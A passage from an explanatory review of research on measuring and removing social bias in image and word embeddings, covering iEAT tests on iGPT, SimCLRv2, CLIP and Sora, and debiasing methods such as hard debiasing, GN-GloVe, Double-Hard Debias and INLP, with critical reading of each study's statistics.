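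Both encoders learned from the same ImageNet pictures, yet only iGPT showed the biases about science, skin tone and weight. Steed and Caliskan suggested that SimCLRv2, which learns from blurred and recoloured copies of pictures, becomes better suited to recognising objects than to picking up social patterns. They thought the biases came from the people and things that appear together in web photographs. If White people appear more often in wedding pictures, for instance, an encoder could link them with pleasant things without being given the label "groom". They supported this with other researchers' counts of which people appear in which settings in image collections, but did not test it by retraining an encoder on altered pictures.

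### Race and gender together

The human tests did not cover combinations of race and gender. Steed and Caliskan therefore collected 20 pictures each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and ran 16 more tests on iGPT. The results for pleasantness were as follows, with the group that scored as more pleasant named first:

| Comparison | d |
|---|---|
| White people, Black people | 1.16 |
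| White men, Black men | 0.88 |
| White women, Black women | 1.51 |
| White men, Black women | 0.83 |
| White women, Black men | 1.46 |
| Women, men | 0.39 |
| White women, White men | 0.79 |
| Black women, Black men | 0.17 (not significant) |

Steed and Caliskan concluded that their results supported three hypotheses from social psychology. One is that stereotypes about a race mostly follow stereotypes about its men. In the text, they call the difference between White and Black women insignificant, which would fit this hypothesis. But their table gives that difference a d of 1.51 and a p-value below 0.001, the largest effect of the 16. If the table is right, the overall race score of 1.16 is almost as close to the women's score as to the men's 0.88, and the results give the hypothesis very little support.

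Another hypothesis predicts that stereotypes about gender mostly follow stereotypes about White men and women. Steed and Caliskan pointed out that women scored as significantly more pleasant than men only among White people. However, the overall score (0.39) is closer to the score for Black people (0.17) than to that for White people (0.79).

The hypothesis that combinations of race and gender produce biases of their own has better support, though some of the results are odd. iGPT associated men with careers more than women (d = 0.81), and the gap was larger between White men and White women (0.97). The gap between White men and Black women was not significant (0.20). Black men were more strongly associated with careers than White men (0.89). Steed and Caliskan suggested that ImageNet may contain few pictures of Black men in less stereotypically male settings.

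iGPT's association of men with science also changed, from a d of 0.44 on the original pictures to 0.00 on the new set, which had equal numbers of Black and White people. Both sets had 40 pictures per gender, so sample size can't explain the difference. Steed and Caliskan had expected a stronger association on the new set, because they thought a shortage of non-White women in the original pictures would make the bias look smaller than it was.

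### What iGPT draws

iGPT can also complete a picture, which gave Steed and Caliskan a way to look at its output. They took ten artificial portraits, five of women and five of men, cropped them below the neck, and had iGPT fill in the rest eight times for each. Of the 40 completions for women, 52.5% showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for men, 42.5% showed a suit or other career clothing, and 7.5% showed a bare chest or a low-cut top.

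Steed and Caliskan presented this experiment as a qualitative case study. The gap in sexualised clothing is large, but it comes from ten faces, and eight completions of the same face are not independent observations. They gave no figure for women in career clothing, so the experiment doesn't show how much more often iGPT generated career clothing for men than for women.

In an appendix, Steed and Caliskan ran iEAT on the layer iGPT uses to predict the next pixel. Only 2 of the 15 tests were significant, and the layer did not even associate flowers with pleasantness (d = −0.32). The original weapon test gave a d of −1.64, close to the lowest possible score, but its p-value was 1.00 because the test detects only effects in the same direction as human bias. By this measure the layer had almost no human-like bias, yet iGPT used it to produce stereotyped image completions. A low iEAT score for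 one layer is therefore poor evidence that a model's output is free of stereotypes.

### How much depends on the choice of pictures?

Steed and Caliskan counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. They also ran 30 tests (15 on each encoder) without correcting for the number of tests. If the encoders contained no bias, about three of the 30 results would be significant by chance. Thirteen were significant, so chance can't explain the results as a whole.

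The lenient threshold matters little for the headline figure. With a limit of 0.05, ten results pass, and each of the eight biases still appears in at least one encoder. Under a strict correction, which divides 0.05 by the 30 tests, only three results certainly pass: weight in iGPT, and careers and flowers in SimCLRv2. Four more might pass, but Steed and Caliskan reported their p-values only as below 0.01.

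The size of the picture sets is a bigger concern. Several groups in the tests had 4 to 10 pictures, and Steed and Caliskan blamed these small sets for the seven tests that failed to reproduce a human bias. That explanation is reasonable for the age test, where young people scored as more pleasant in both encoders (d = 0.42 and 0.59) with only six pictures per group. It explains less about the test of gay and straight people, where the effects were close to zero (d = −0.03 and 0.04). The tests of weapons, skin tone and weight gave significant results despite small sets.

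The race test shows most clearly that results can depend on the pictures used. With six pictures per group, iGPT's d was −0.62, meaning that Black people scored as more pleasant. With 40 per group, d was 1.16, in the opposite direction. The larger sample is more trustworthy, but the source also differed, since the six came from the human test and the 40 from web searches. SimCLRv2 scored almost the same as iGPT on the six-picture sets (−0.57), so something about those pictures may have produced the reversed result. A bias-removal method tested on the small sets would have had no human-like race bias to remove.

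To check for false positives, Steed and Caliskan pooled all the pictures from the flower and insect test, randomly divided them into four sets 1,000 times, and ran the test on each division. The p-value was below 0.1 in 10.3% of these tests and below 0.01 in 1.2%, close to the expected 10% and 1%. This shows that the p-values are reliable when the sets differ only by chance. But random mixing also removes any difference in lighting, colour or background between the original sets, so the check can't show whether such a difference produced the original result.

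### Biases in a network that has learned nothing

In *A study on the distribution of social biases*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) found evidence of this problem. They ran 39 tests with Steed and Caliskan's pictures on 11 image encoders trained on ImageNet without labels. For comparison, they included a network of the same design with random weights. It still produced many significant results, though it had not been trained on any pictures and so could not have learned a stereotype.

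They suspected that the pictures themselves caused the biases in the untrained network, and tested this on 13 of those biases. They shuffled the pixels of the pictures in the two target sets, which keeps the amount of each colour but destroys every shape. In a test of weapons and tools against Black and White faces, for example, they shuffled the pictures of the objects but not the faces. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. Shuffled Wikipedia text gave a similar result.

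One simple explanation is brightness. Sirotkin and colleagues noted that the pleasant pictures and the pictures of light skin contain brighter pixels, while the unpleasant pictures are darker. Suppose an encoder records only how bright and how dark a picture is. Sunsets and light-skinned faces both get the vector (0.8, 0.6), and morgues and dark-skinned faces both get (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between a light-skinned face and a sunset is 1, and between that face and a morgue it is 0.96. For a dark-skinned face, the cosines are reversed. The associations are therefore 0.04 and −0.04, and since every picture in a group is the same, d is 2, the maximum. The encoder would appear to have an extreme racial bias even though it can't recognise a face.

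Sirotkin and colleagues found that in the first block of layers, which responds to simple visual features such as brightness, many of the biases common to all their models linked pleasantness with skin tone or weight. This casts doubt on two of Steed and Caliskan's largest effects, iGPT's scores of 1.26 and 1.67 on the skin-tone and weight tests. Sirotkin and colleagues did not examine iGPT, so its scores could still reflect a learned stereotype. SimCLRv2 showed neither bias on the same pictures, so brightness evidently does not determine the result in every encoder. An untrained copy of iGPT would be a good control, because its scores could not have come from training.

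Uneven embedding spaces may also cause errors. Ono and colleagues list iEAT among the tests with this weakness, but they tried their whitening correction only on text, so how much it would change the image results is unknown.

### Learning methods and layers

The comparison between trained encoders is less vulnerable to these problems because all of them processed the same test pictures and used the same 50-layer network design, ResNet-50. They differed in their training tasks. Contrastive encoders such as SimCLR learn to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same picture, and most also learn to push the vectors of different pictures apart. Other encoders learn to predict how far a picture has been rotated, to solve a jigsaw puzzle, or to sort pictures into clusters.

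At a p-value below 0.01, Sirotkin and colleagues found 8 to 12 biases in the final embeddings of the contrastive encoders. They found none in the encoder that predicts rotation and two in one that learns by clustering. A permutation test comparing five contrastive encoders with five others gave a p-value of 0.045 for the difference. That is only modest evidence, and a non-contrastive encoder that predicts the relative position of two patches was among the most biased.

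The same model was among the least accurate, at 49% on ImageNet, so the number of biases did not simply rise with accuracy. Sirotkin and colleagues suggested that contrastive training strengthens accidental similarities between pictures of a group and pictures of a concept, but they did not test this directly.

The number of biases also changed from layer to layer. Their combined strength was often high in the first block, lowest around the third and fourth, and higher again in the fifth. Sirotkin and colleagues therefore advised developers to consider bias as well as accuracy when choosing a layer. In one contrastive encoder, embeddings from the fifth block and the final layer differed by only 0.01 percentage points in accuracy but by 9% in the combined strength of their biases. The precaution is easy to take, but a 9% difference is small for a test that can find biases in an untrained network.

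### When a model sees a picture and a word together

Before iEAT, *Measuring Social Biases in Grounded Vision and Language Embeddings* (Ross, Katz and Barbu, 2020) extended WEAT to models that process a picture and a text together. In these models, the embedding of the word "lawyer" depends partly on the picture that accompanies it. Ross and colleagues tested two of them, VisualBERT and ViLBERT, with 10,228 images. Two existing collections of captioned pictures had too few pictures of some groups for most of the tests, so they gathered the complete set from Google Images.

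They first measured bias across all the pictures, regardless of which group each showed. With single-word embeddings, the scores for gender and occupation were 0.91 for VisualBERT and 1.80 for ViLBERT. Then they gave the models evidence against the stereotype. They compared "woman" only with occupation words whose pictures showed women in those jobs, and "man" only with words whose pictures showed men. If the models had relied on what the pictures showed, the scores should have fallen towards zero, but they fell only to 0.79 and 1.77.

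Some scores even rose, such as ViLBERT's on a test of the angry Black woman stereotype, which went from 0.26 to 1.61. This increase is hard to interpret because the second experiment compares each group with a different set of pictures, and the score can also reflect other differences between those sets.

In a third experiment, Ross and colleagues kept the word for the group fixed and changed whether the pictures matched it. With the Google pictures, this made little difference to the association between gender and occupation, and they concluded that the biases came mostly from language. But when ViLBERT was given pictures from its own training collection, changing them had an effect of 1.89, close to the maximum, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. Pictures may matter more when they resemble those in the training data. In either case, adding a counter-stereotypical picture to the input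 did not reliably reduce bias.

### iEAT since 2025

Researchers have since applied iEAT to vision transformers and to many versions of CLIP. The largest study, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), ran 26 tests on 131 CLIP models. Some tests used only pictures, some only text and some both. To reduce the influence of odd pictures, Ghate and colleagues replaced the pleasant and unpleasant images with ones from a collection that people had rated. This lowered the variance of the scores across all tests by only 4.8%, so most of the variation had other causes.

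The result had the same direction as in humans in 79% of the 3,406 cases. Agreement was probably lower for social groups, because that figure includes flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons, for which the associations were strong and consistent. When the test used only pictures, older people scored on average as more pleasant than younger people, the opposite of the result in humans and in tests with text. A removal method that corrected the age bias in CLIP's text embeddings could therefore worsen the bias in its image embeddings if it pushed both in the same direction.

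Ghate and colleagues found that the training dataset was the best predictor of bias. Models trained on data selected by a neural network scored 0.61 higher in d than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers replaced people's names with the word "person". The model's architecture, number of parameters and amount of training data had no significant effect. These results are compatible with those of Sirotkin and colleagues, who changed the learning method but kept the training pictures the same, because Ghate and colleagues compared only CLIP models, which all learn in the same way.

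They also found that more accurate models tended to have stronger associations in some tests. On pictures alone, the correlation between d and accuracy over 35 tasks was 0.81 for instruments and weapons and 0.35 for race. For gender, it was negative in two of the other settings. These correlations use overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the models make more errors for one group than another. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It uses a version of the test with a single target group to trace bias from the encoder into image retrieval.

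Sun, Saxon and colleagues (2026), in *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, adapted iEAT to video. They generated 30 five-second videos for each concept with OpenAI's Sora, used CLIP to embed 20 frames from each video, and averaged the embeddings. White people scored as more pleasant than Black people (d = 1.13), and women as more pleasant than men (d = 1.07). Across 17 occupations, the gender scores correlated at 0.93 with the share of men in each job.

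These scores reflect both Sora, which made the videos, and CLIP, which supplied the embeddings. The occupation results are fairly convincing evidence about Sora, since human judges agreed with the direction of the significant ones. The pleasantness results are weaker evidence. The videos of each group showed a face on a grey background, and CLIP might place White faces closer to pleasant scenes even if Sora depicted every group the same way.

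Sun and colleagues also tried prompts that told Sora to avoid bias. These shifted the videos towards women and Black people, whatever the original bias. The shift reduced bias for jobs that Sora had associated with White men, but strengthened its existing association of janitors and postal workers with Black people. An average over all occupations would hide this difference, which is a reason to report the direction of each score as well as its size.

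A smaller association score can also be a sign that a model has been damaged. In *I-CARE*, Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) used a test derived from iEAT to study unlearning, which changes a model so that it can no longer produce a chosen concept. They used three methods to make the image generator Stable Diffusion forget one person, dog breed or type of scene at a time, and compared the pictures it generated before and after. Associations tended to weaken with every method. One method especially weakened stereotypical associations, such as that between men and politicians, although the aim was to forget individual people, not to reduce gender bias. Benitez Pereira and colleagues interpreted the decline as a loss of general knowledge. Debiasing an encoder could cause the same loss, and iEAT alone could not distinguish a fairer encoder from one that had become worse at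 recognising pictures.

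## What happens when the gender direction is removed from word vectors?

In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues published hard debiasing, one of the first methods for removing gender bias from embeddings. It edits finished word vectors, so developers can use it without retraining a model. The method finds the direction along which words such as "she" and "he" differ, then removes that direction from the vector of every word that should not be gendered. By their own measures, it removed most of the bias and did almost no harm. Gonen and Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that a simple program could still sort the edited words by whether they had been "male" or "female" before the edit.

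### Neutralise and equalise

Bolukbasi and colleagues used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles and rescaled each vector to length 1. Their method removes the gender component from every word, including "nurse" and "shoes", except those that refer to one gender by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman". To list these exceptions, the researchers picked 218 words with the help of dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find more among 3 million words and phrases, for a total of 6,449. If the classifier wrongly adds a stereotyped word to the list, that word keeps its bias.

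To find the gender direction, they used ten pairs, including she/he, daughter/son and Mary/John. The differences between the pairs are not parallel, partly because a word like "man" can also mean humanity or serve as a verb. They therefore subtracted each pair's average from its two words and took the first principal component, the direction along which the results vary most. With g as this direction, scaled to length 1, the first step (neutralising) is:

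$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{w-(w\cdot g)\,g}{\|w-(w\cdot g)\,g\|}$$

The top subtracts the word's gender component, and the bottom rescales what is left to length 1.

Neutralising is not enough for a word such as "babysit", which is much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". The two grandparents differ in more than the gender direction, so "babysit" could stay closer to one of them even with no gender component of its own. The second step (equalising) gives both words in a pair the same non-gender part:

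$$w_{\text{new}}=\nu+\sqrt{1-\|\nu\|^2}\;\frac{w_g-\mu_g}{\|w_g-\mu_g\|}$$

Here μ is the average of the pair, the subscript g marks the part of a vector along the gender direction, and ν is μ without that part.

Suppose the first of two coordinates is gender, with female words on the negative side. "Grandmother" is (−0.28, 0.96) and "grandfather" is (0.6, 0.8). Their average is (0.16, 0.88), and setting its gender coordinate to zero gives ν = (0, 0.88). The square root, √(1 − ‖ν‖²), is 0.47, so the new vectors are (−0.47, 0.88) and (0.47, 0.88). Before this step, a neutralised "babysit" at (0, 1) had a cosine of 0.96 with "grandmother" and 0.80 with "grandfather". Afterwards, its cosine with each is 0.88.

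Equalising also destroys some useful differences. A language model should find "to grandfather a regulation" more likely than "to grandmother a regulation". Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer variant, which looks for a transformation T that changes the vectors as little as possible while shrinking the gender component of neutral words:

$$\min_T\;\|(TW)^\top(TW)-W^\top W\|_F^2+\lambda\,\|(TN)^\top(TB)\|_F^2$$

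W contains the vectors of all words, N contains those of the neutral words, and B is the gender direction. The first term adds up the squared changes in the inner products between words, and the second adds up the squared gender components that remain in the neutral words. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2.

### The results in 2016

In a test of the method, ten US crowd workers judged each of 150 computer-generated analogies to "she is to he". At least five of the ten called 29 of the analogies (19%) stereotypes. Hard debiasing reduced this share to 6% and left the number of appropriate analogies, such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer, about the same. It also changed the answer to "he is to doctor as she is to…" from "nurse" to "physician". Soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes.

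The vectors did about as well as before on three standard benchmarks, two of word similarity and one of analogies:

| Benchmark | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Similarity (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The benchmark scores are good evidence that the edit did little damage. The crowd result is weaker evidence that the edit removed bias, because much of the drop follows from the method itself. The program scores "doctor" and "nurse" by whether the difference between their vectors points the same way as the difference between "he" and "she". After equalising, "he" and "she" differ only along the gender direction. Neutralising removes that direction from "doctor" and "nurse", so their difference has no component along it and the pair scores zero.

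Analogy results also depend heavily on the search settings. Nissim and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the original vectors for "man is to doctor as woman is to…", with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. When they raised the maximum distance allowed between "doctor" and the answer from 0.8 to 0.9 and then to 1.2, the answer changed from "doctors" to "nurse" to "woman".

### Training gender into one coordinate

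Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised two objections to hard debiasing. It passes on the mistakes of the classifier that picks the gender-specific words, and it deletes gender information that fields such as medicine may need. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, trains new vectors from scratch on the same text with a different objective, which collects gender in the last coordinate:

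$$J=J_G+\lambda_d J_D+\lambda_e J_E$$

J_G is the usual GloVe objective. J_D pushes words that are male by definition and words that are female by definition to opposite ends of the last coordinate. J_E penalises any gender component in the other coordinates of neutral words. A developer can then keep the whole vector or drop the last coordinate.

The average gender component of occupation words was 0.080 in ordinary GloVe vectors, 0.052 in GN-GloVe and 0.019 after hard debiasing. But GN-GloVe did better at distinguishing words that differ in gender by definition from stereotypes. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 440 questions, each with four word pairs, and checked which pair best matched he/she. One pair differed in gender by definition (waiter/waitress), one was a stereotype (doctor/nurse), and two had nothing to do with gender (dog/cat).

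Kaneko and Bollegala (2019), in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, used the same questions to test a method for editing finished vectors. They trained one network to rewrite each vector and another to reconstruct the original from the result. The rewritten vectors had to preserve gender in feminine and masculine words but lose it in neutral words and in 166 stereotyped professions. The table shows how often each kind of pair came first:

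| Vectors | Definition | Stereotype | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 80.2% | 10.9% | 8.9% |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 84.1% | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| GloVe, gender-preserving | 84.3% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| GN-GloVe | 97.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| GN-GloVe, gender-preserving | 98.4% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

GN-GloVe's score overstates its performance, since most of the definitional pairs were also among its training words. On the 40 questions with pairs it had not trained on, it chose the definitional pair 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the hard-debiased vectors. These figures are rough because all 40 questions use the same two pairs. The small effect of the gender-preserving method may come from its settings, which gave accurate reconstruction 10,000 times the weight of each gender goal.

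### Four words after the edit

All three methods aim to make neutral words perpendicular to a gender direction. An invented example with two coordinates, gender first, shows what this can leave behind:

| Word | Before | After zeroing the gender coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (−0.4, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) |
| receptionist | (−0.3, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) |
| engineer | (0.4, −0.9) | (0, −0.9) |
| captain | (0.3, −0.95) | (0, −0.95) |

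If "she" is (−1, 0) and "he" is (1, 0), "nurse" starts with a cosine of 0.41 with "she" and −0.41 with "he". After the edit, all four words have a cosine of 0 with both "she" and "he". But the second coordinate is still positive for the two words that leaned female and negative for the two that leaned male, so anyone can recover the old lean from its sign. The edit also brings words with the same lean slightly closer together, raising the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.994 to 1.

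The second coordinate may be a proxy for gender, such as whether a job deals mainly with patients and visitors or with machines and ships. Zeroing it as well would completely hide the words' original gender lean, but all four vectors would then be (0, 0), making a nurse indistinguishable from an engineer.

Real vectors have hundreds of coordinates, and the gender direction is a small part of most of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured what they called direct bias as the average size of the cosine between neutral words and the gender direction:

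$$\text{DirectBias}=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}|\cos(w,g)|$$

For 327 occupation words, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. A word with this cosine loses 0.08², or 0.6%, of its squared length when the method neutralises it, so most of its similarities to other words hardly change.

### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg tested the published hard-debiased word2vec vectors and GN-GloVe. They excluded the words each method's developers had listed as gendered, then used the original vectors to measure how far each remaining word leaned towards "he" or "she".

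In the first test, they took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words and had a program divide them into two clusters using only their edited vectors. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original lean of the other 4,000. They also counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours had leaned male, and correlated this number with the word's original lean.

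| Test | Word2vec, before | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

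In three WEATs, male and female first names were still significantly associated with career versus family words, mathematics versus arts words, and science versus arts words. The p-values, in that order, were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing, and 0.00008, 0.0003 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe.

Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but does not determine it. They called analogies "party tricks" and were more concerned about programs that learn from the vectors. Even with the edited vectors, a program that screens CVs could learn from past decisions to prefer some male-leaning words and extend that preference to others, without using "he" or "she".

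The clustering figure overstates how much stereotype survived, because the test uses the most extreme words. The female list included "bra", "breastfeeding" and "mums", which the removal of gendered words had missed, and the male list included "rookie" and "training camp". A program could separate many of these by topic, and losing the link between "bra" and "breastfeeding" would make an embedding worse without making it fairer. The professions are a better test of stereotypes. Hard debiasing made more difference on that test, but a correlation of 0.606 is still substantial.

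Other researchers repeated the clustering test with mixed results. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) applied hard debiasing to three sets of Dutch vectors. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points in one set, by 0.4 in another and not at all in the third. Wang, Lin and colleagues found much larger drops in English in *Double-Hard Debias* (2020). With 500 words of each gender, accuracy after hard debiasing was 74.3% for word2vec and 62.1% for GloVe. They did not rescale the vectors to length 1, which may explain part of the difference. They got 100% for GN-GloVe, while Gonen and Goldberg got 85.6% from the same published vectors. The test is therefore good at showing that gender information remains, but it does not reliably measure how much.

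### What the 2016 paper had said about indirect bias

Bolukbasi and colleagues already knew that gender associations could link neutral words to each other. One of their goals was to reduce this indirect bias, which they distinguished from the direct bias between a neutral word and a word like "she". They noted that deleting every gendered word from the vocabulary would not remove indirect bias, since "receptionist" would still be closer to "softball" than to "football".

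They proposed a measure for it, the share of the similarity between two words that comes from the gender direction:

$$\beta(w,v)=\frac{w\cdot v-\dfrac{w_\perp\cdot v_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|\,\|v_\perp\|}}{w\cdot v}$$

Here w⊥ is the vector w without its gender component. For "receptionist" and "softball", β was 67%. Before debiasing, the five occupations furthest towards "softball" on a line from "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. After debiasing, they were pitcher, infielder, major leaguer, bookkeeper and investigator.

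Bolukbasi and colleagues called their result for one pair of sports a promising qualitative improvement. They admitted that indirect bias was hard to quantify, because nobody knows how much of the similarity between two words is due to gender. Yet their discussion relies on that one pair to claim that hard debiasing "significantly reduces both direct and indirect gender bias". Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged in a footnote that the 2016 paper had mentioned indirect bias, but objected that the paper treated it mostly as a nuance and did not measure its extent before and after debiasing.

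The β measure counts only similarity that comes from the gender direction, so it could not have revealed the problem. In the four-word example, β for "nurse" and "receptionist" is −0.6%, which would suggest that their similarity is unrelated to gender. Yet the second coordinate still sorts all four words by the gender they leaned toward before the direction was removed.

### Would a better direction help?

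One possible explanation is that ten pairs are too few. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that projection can have the same effect as training on text in which every other word appears equally often with both members of a pair. The proof requires that the vectors reproduce the word counts without error, that they keep their original lengths, and that developers remove every direction in which the chosen pairs differ, not just the main one. Hard debiasing as published in 2016 meets neither of the last two conditions. Even when all three hold, the guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so a word made neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman".

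Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested that this might explain why Gonen and Goldberg could still cluster the words, but it is probably only part of the explanation. In the four-word example, each word is already perfectly neutral between "he" and "she", and adding more pairs that differ only in the first coordinate would change nothing.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, tried removing more directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText vectors. The first principal component accounted for about 48% of the variance in the differences between gendered pairs, the first five for nearly 80%, and the first ten for over 93%. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three sets of vectors. WEAT scores fell more slowly and unevenly as they removed more components, sometimes rising again, and removing any single component had little effect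 on them. Removing more components also moved the vectors further from their original positions, and words generally kept fewer of their original nearest neighbours.

Some of these results are true by construction. If the first component is the gender direction, removing it must bring direct bias to zero, and each further removal can only move a vector further from where it started. The WEAT scores and the lost neighbours are more informative, because they suggest that deleting a few more gender components does not solve the problem and makes the vectors lose meaning.

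A curved boundary might also capture gender better than a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell (2020), in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, built nonlinear versions of hard debiasing and repeated the classifier test. They neutralised all words, including gendered ones. For word2vec, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 70.2% with the linear method and to between 71.5% and 72.0% with the nonlinear ones. For GloVe, it fell from 97.8% to 75.7% with the linear method and to 75.3%, 75.4% and 91.4% with the nonlinear ones.

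Vargas and Cotterell concluded that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that the nonlinear methods they tested are no better. If a classifier is right 70% of the time on a balanced set, the vectors still contain a good deal of gender information. Later methods extend the linear approach and try to remove all the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

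Wang and colleagues attributed the remaining bias to word frequency. When they retrained GloVe after doubling the number of sentences containing "boy", the length of the difference between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Since the gender direction is computed from such differences, it partly reflects how common the words are. Their method, Double-Hard Debias, removes one component related to frequency before applying hard debiasing. Clustering accuracy for 500 words of each gender then fell to 55.5% for GloVe and 52.3% for word2vec, close to chance.

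These two figures are less impressive than they look, because Wang and colleagues chose which component to remove by trying each one and picking the one whose removal gave the lowest clustering accuracy. On a WEAT of career and family words, which played no part in the choice, Double-Hard Debias did little better than hard debiasing. For GloVe, the effect size d was 1.81 originally, 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.53 after Double-Hard Debias.

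### Effects on finished systems

The practical question is whether projection makes a system built on the vectors fairer. It seems to help with coreference resolution. In a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", a biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype than when the sentence has "she" instead. The gap in performance (F1 score, in points) between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences of one type was as follows in two studies that trained the same kind of coreference model:

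| Vectors | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 30.2 | 29.0 |
| GN-GloVe | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| GN-GloVe without the gender coordinate | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Hard-debiased GloVe | 15.7 | 19.7 |
| Double-Hard Debias | – | 7.7 |

Every method narrowed the gap in both studies, but the studies differ on whether hard debiasing or GN-GloVe works better, so a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The improvement makes sense because the task depends on how closely "he" and "she" match an occupation, which is the direct association that the methods remove.

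Hard debiasing had the opposite effect on a classifier that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, trained the classifier on 397,340 biographies covering 28 occupations. They measured the gap in true-positive rate between men and women, averaged over occupations, and also trained a probe to predict the person's gender from the classifier's internal representation of the text. A probe that always guessed the larger group would be right 54% of the time.

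| Vectors | Occupation accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| GloVe, hard-debiased | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| GloVe, all words neutralised | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

Hard debiasing widened the gap and made gender slightly easier to predict. Prost and colleagues attributed this to gender-specific words such as "he" and "Mrs", which the method leaves alone. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small, noisy gender components normally obscure the clear signal from the gender-specific words. Hard debiasing removes this noise but keeps the signal. To support this explanation, they averaged the gender components of the words in each biography. The averages for men and women overlapped heavily when they included all words, but separated clearly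 when they included only gender-specific ones.

The version in the last row neutralises every word, including "he" and "she", and then equalises the pairs, giving both words in each pair the same vector. It narrowed the gap by about a quarter with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from equalising, which reduced the gap to 0.080 by itself. Neutralising alone widened it to 0.103, probably because "he" and "she" also differ outside the gender direction. Prost and colleagues did not report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

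Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that neutralising every word can break legitimate analogies, such as "man is to woman as king is to queen". The losses were small when Wang and colleagues tested a version that also neutralised gendered words. Accuracy on a standard set of semantic analogies fell from 80.5% to 78.6%, and performance on an ordinary coreference test fell from 66.5 to 66.0.

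## Can an attribute be erased so that no linear classifier can find it?

After Gonen and Goldberg showed how much gender information hard debiasing leaves behind, researchers set the stricter goal of changing embeddings so that no linear predictor of the attribute beats a constant guess, a property called linear guardedness. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The last layer of many neural networks works this way, so linear guardedness is meant to keep the attribute out of their decisions. An exact formula for achieving linear guardedness has existed since 2023, but the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the formula.

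### Removing one classifier after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then removes the direction of the classifier's weights from every embedding, using the same kind of projection that hard debiasing applies to the gender direction. The classifier now gives every embedding the same score, so it can no longer predict the attribute. But a new classifier may find the attribute along another direction, so INLP trains one on the edited embeddings, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

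Suppose group 1 consists of the points (1, 1) and (2, 0), and group 0 of (−1, −1) and (−2, 0). The linear classifier that separates them by the widest margin adds the two coordinates, which gives 2 for group 1 and −2 for group 0. Removing its direction, (1, 1), moves group 1 to (0, 0) and (1, −1), and group 0 to (0, 0) and (−1, 1). A second linear classifier can still get three of the four points right. Removing that classifier's direction as well moves all four points to (0, 0), which erases the group along with all the other information in the points.

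Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, using 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data brought accuracy down to 54.4%, compared with 80.7% for ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

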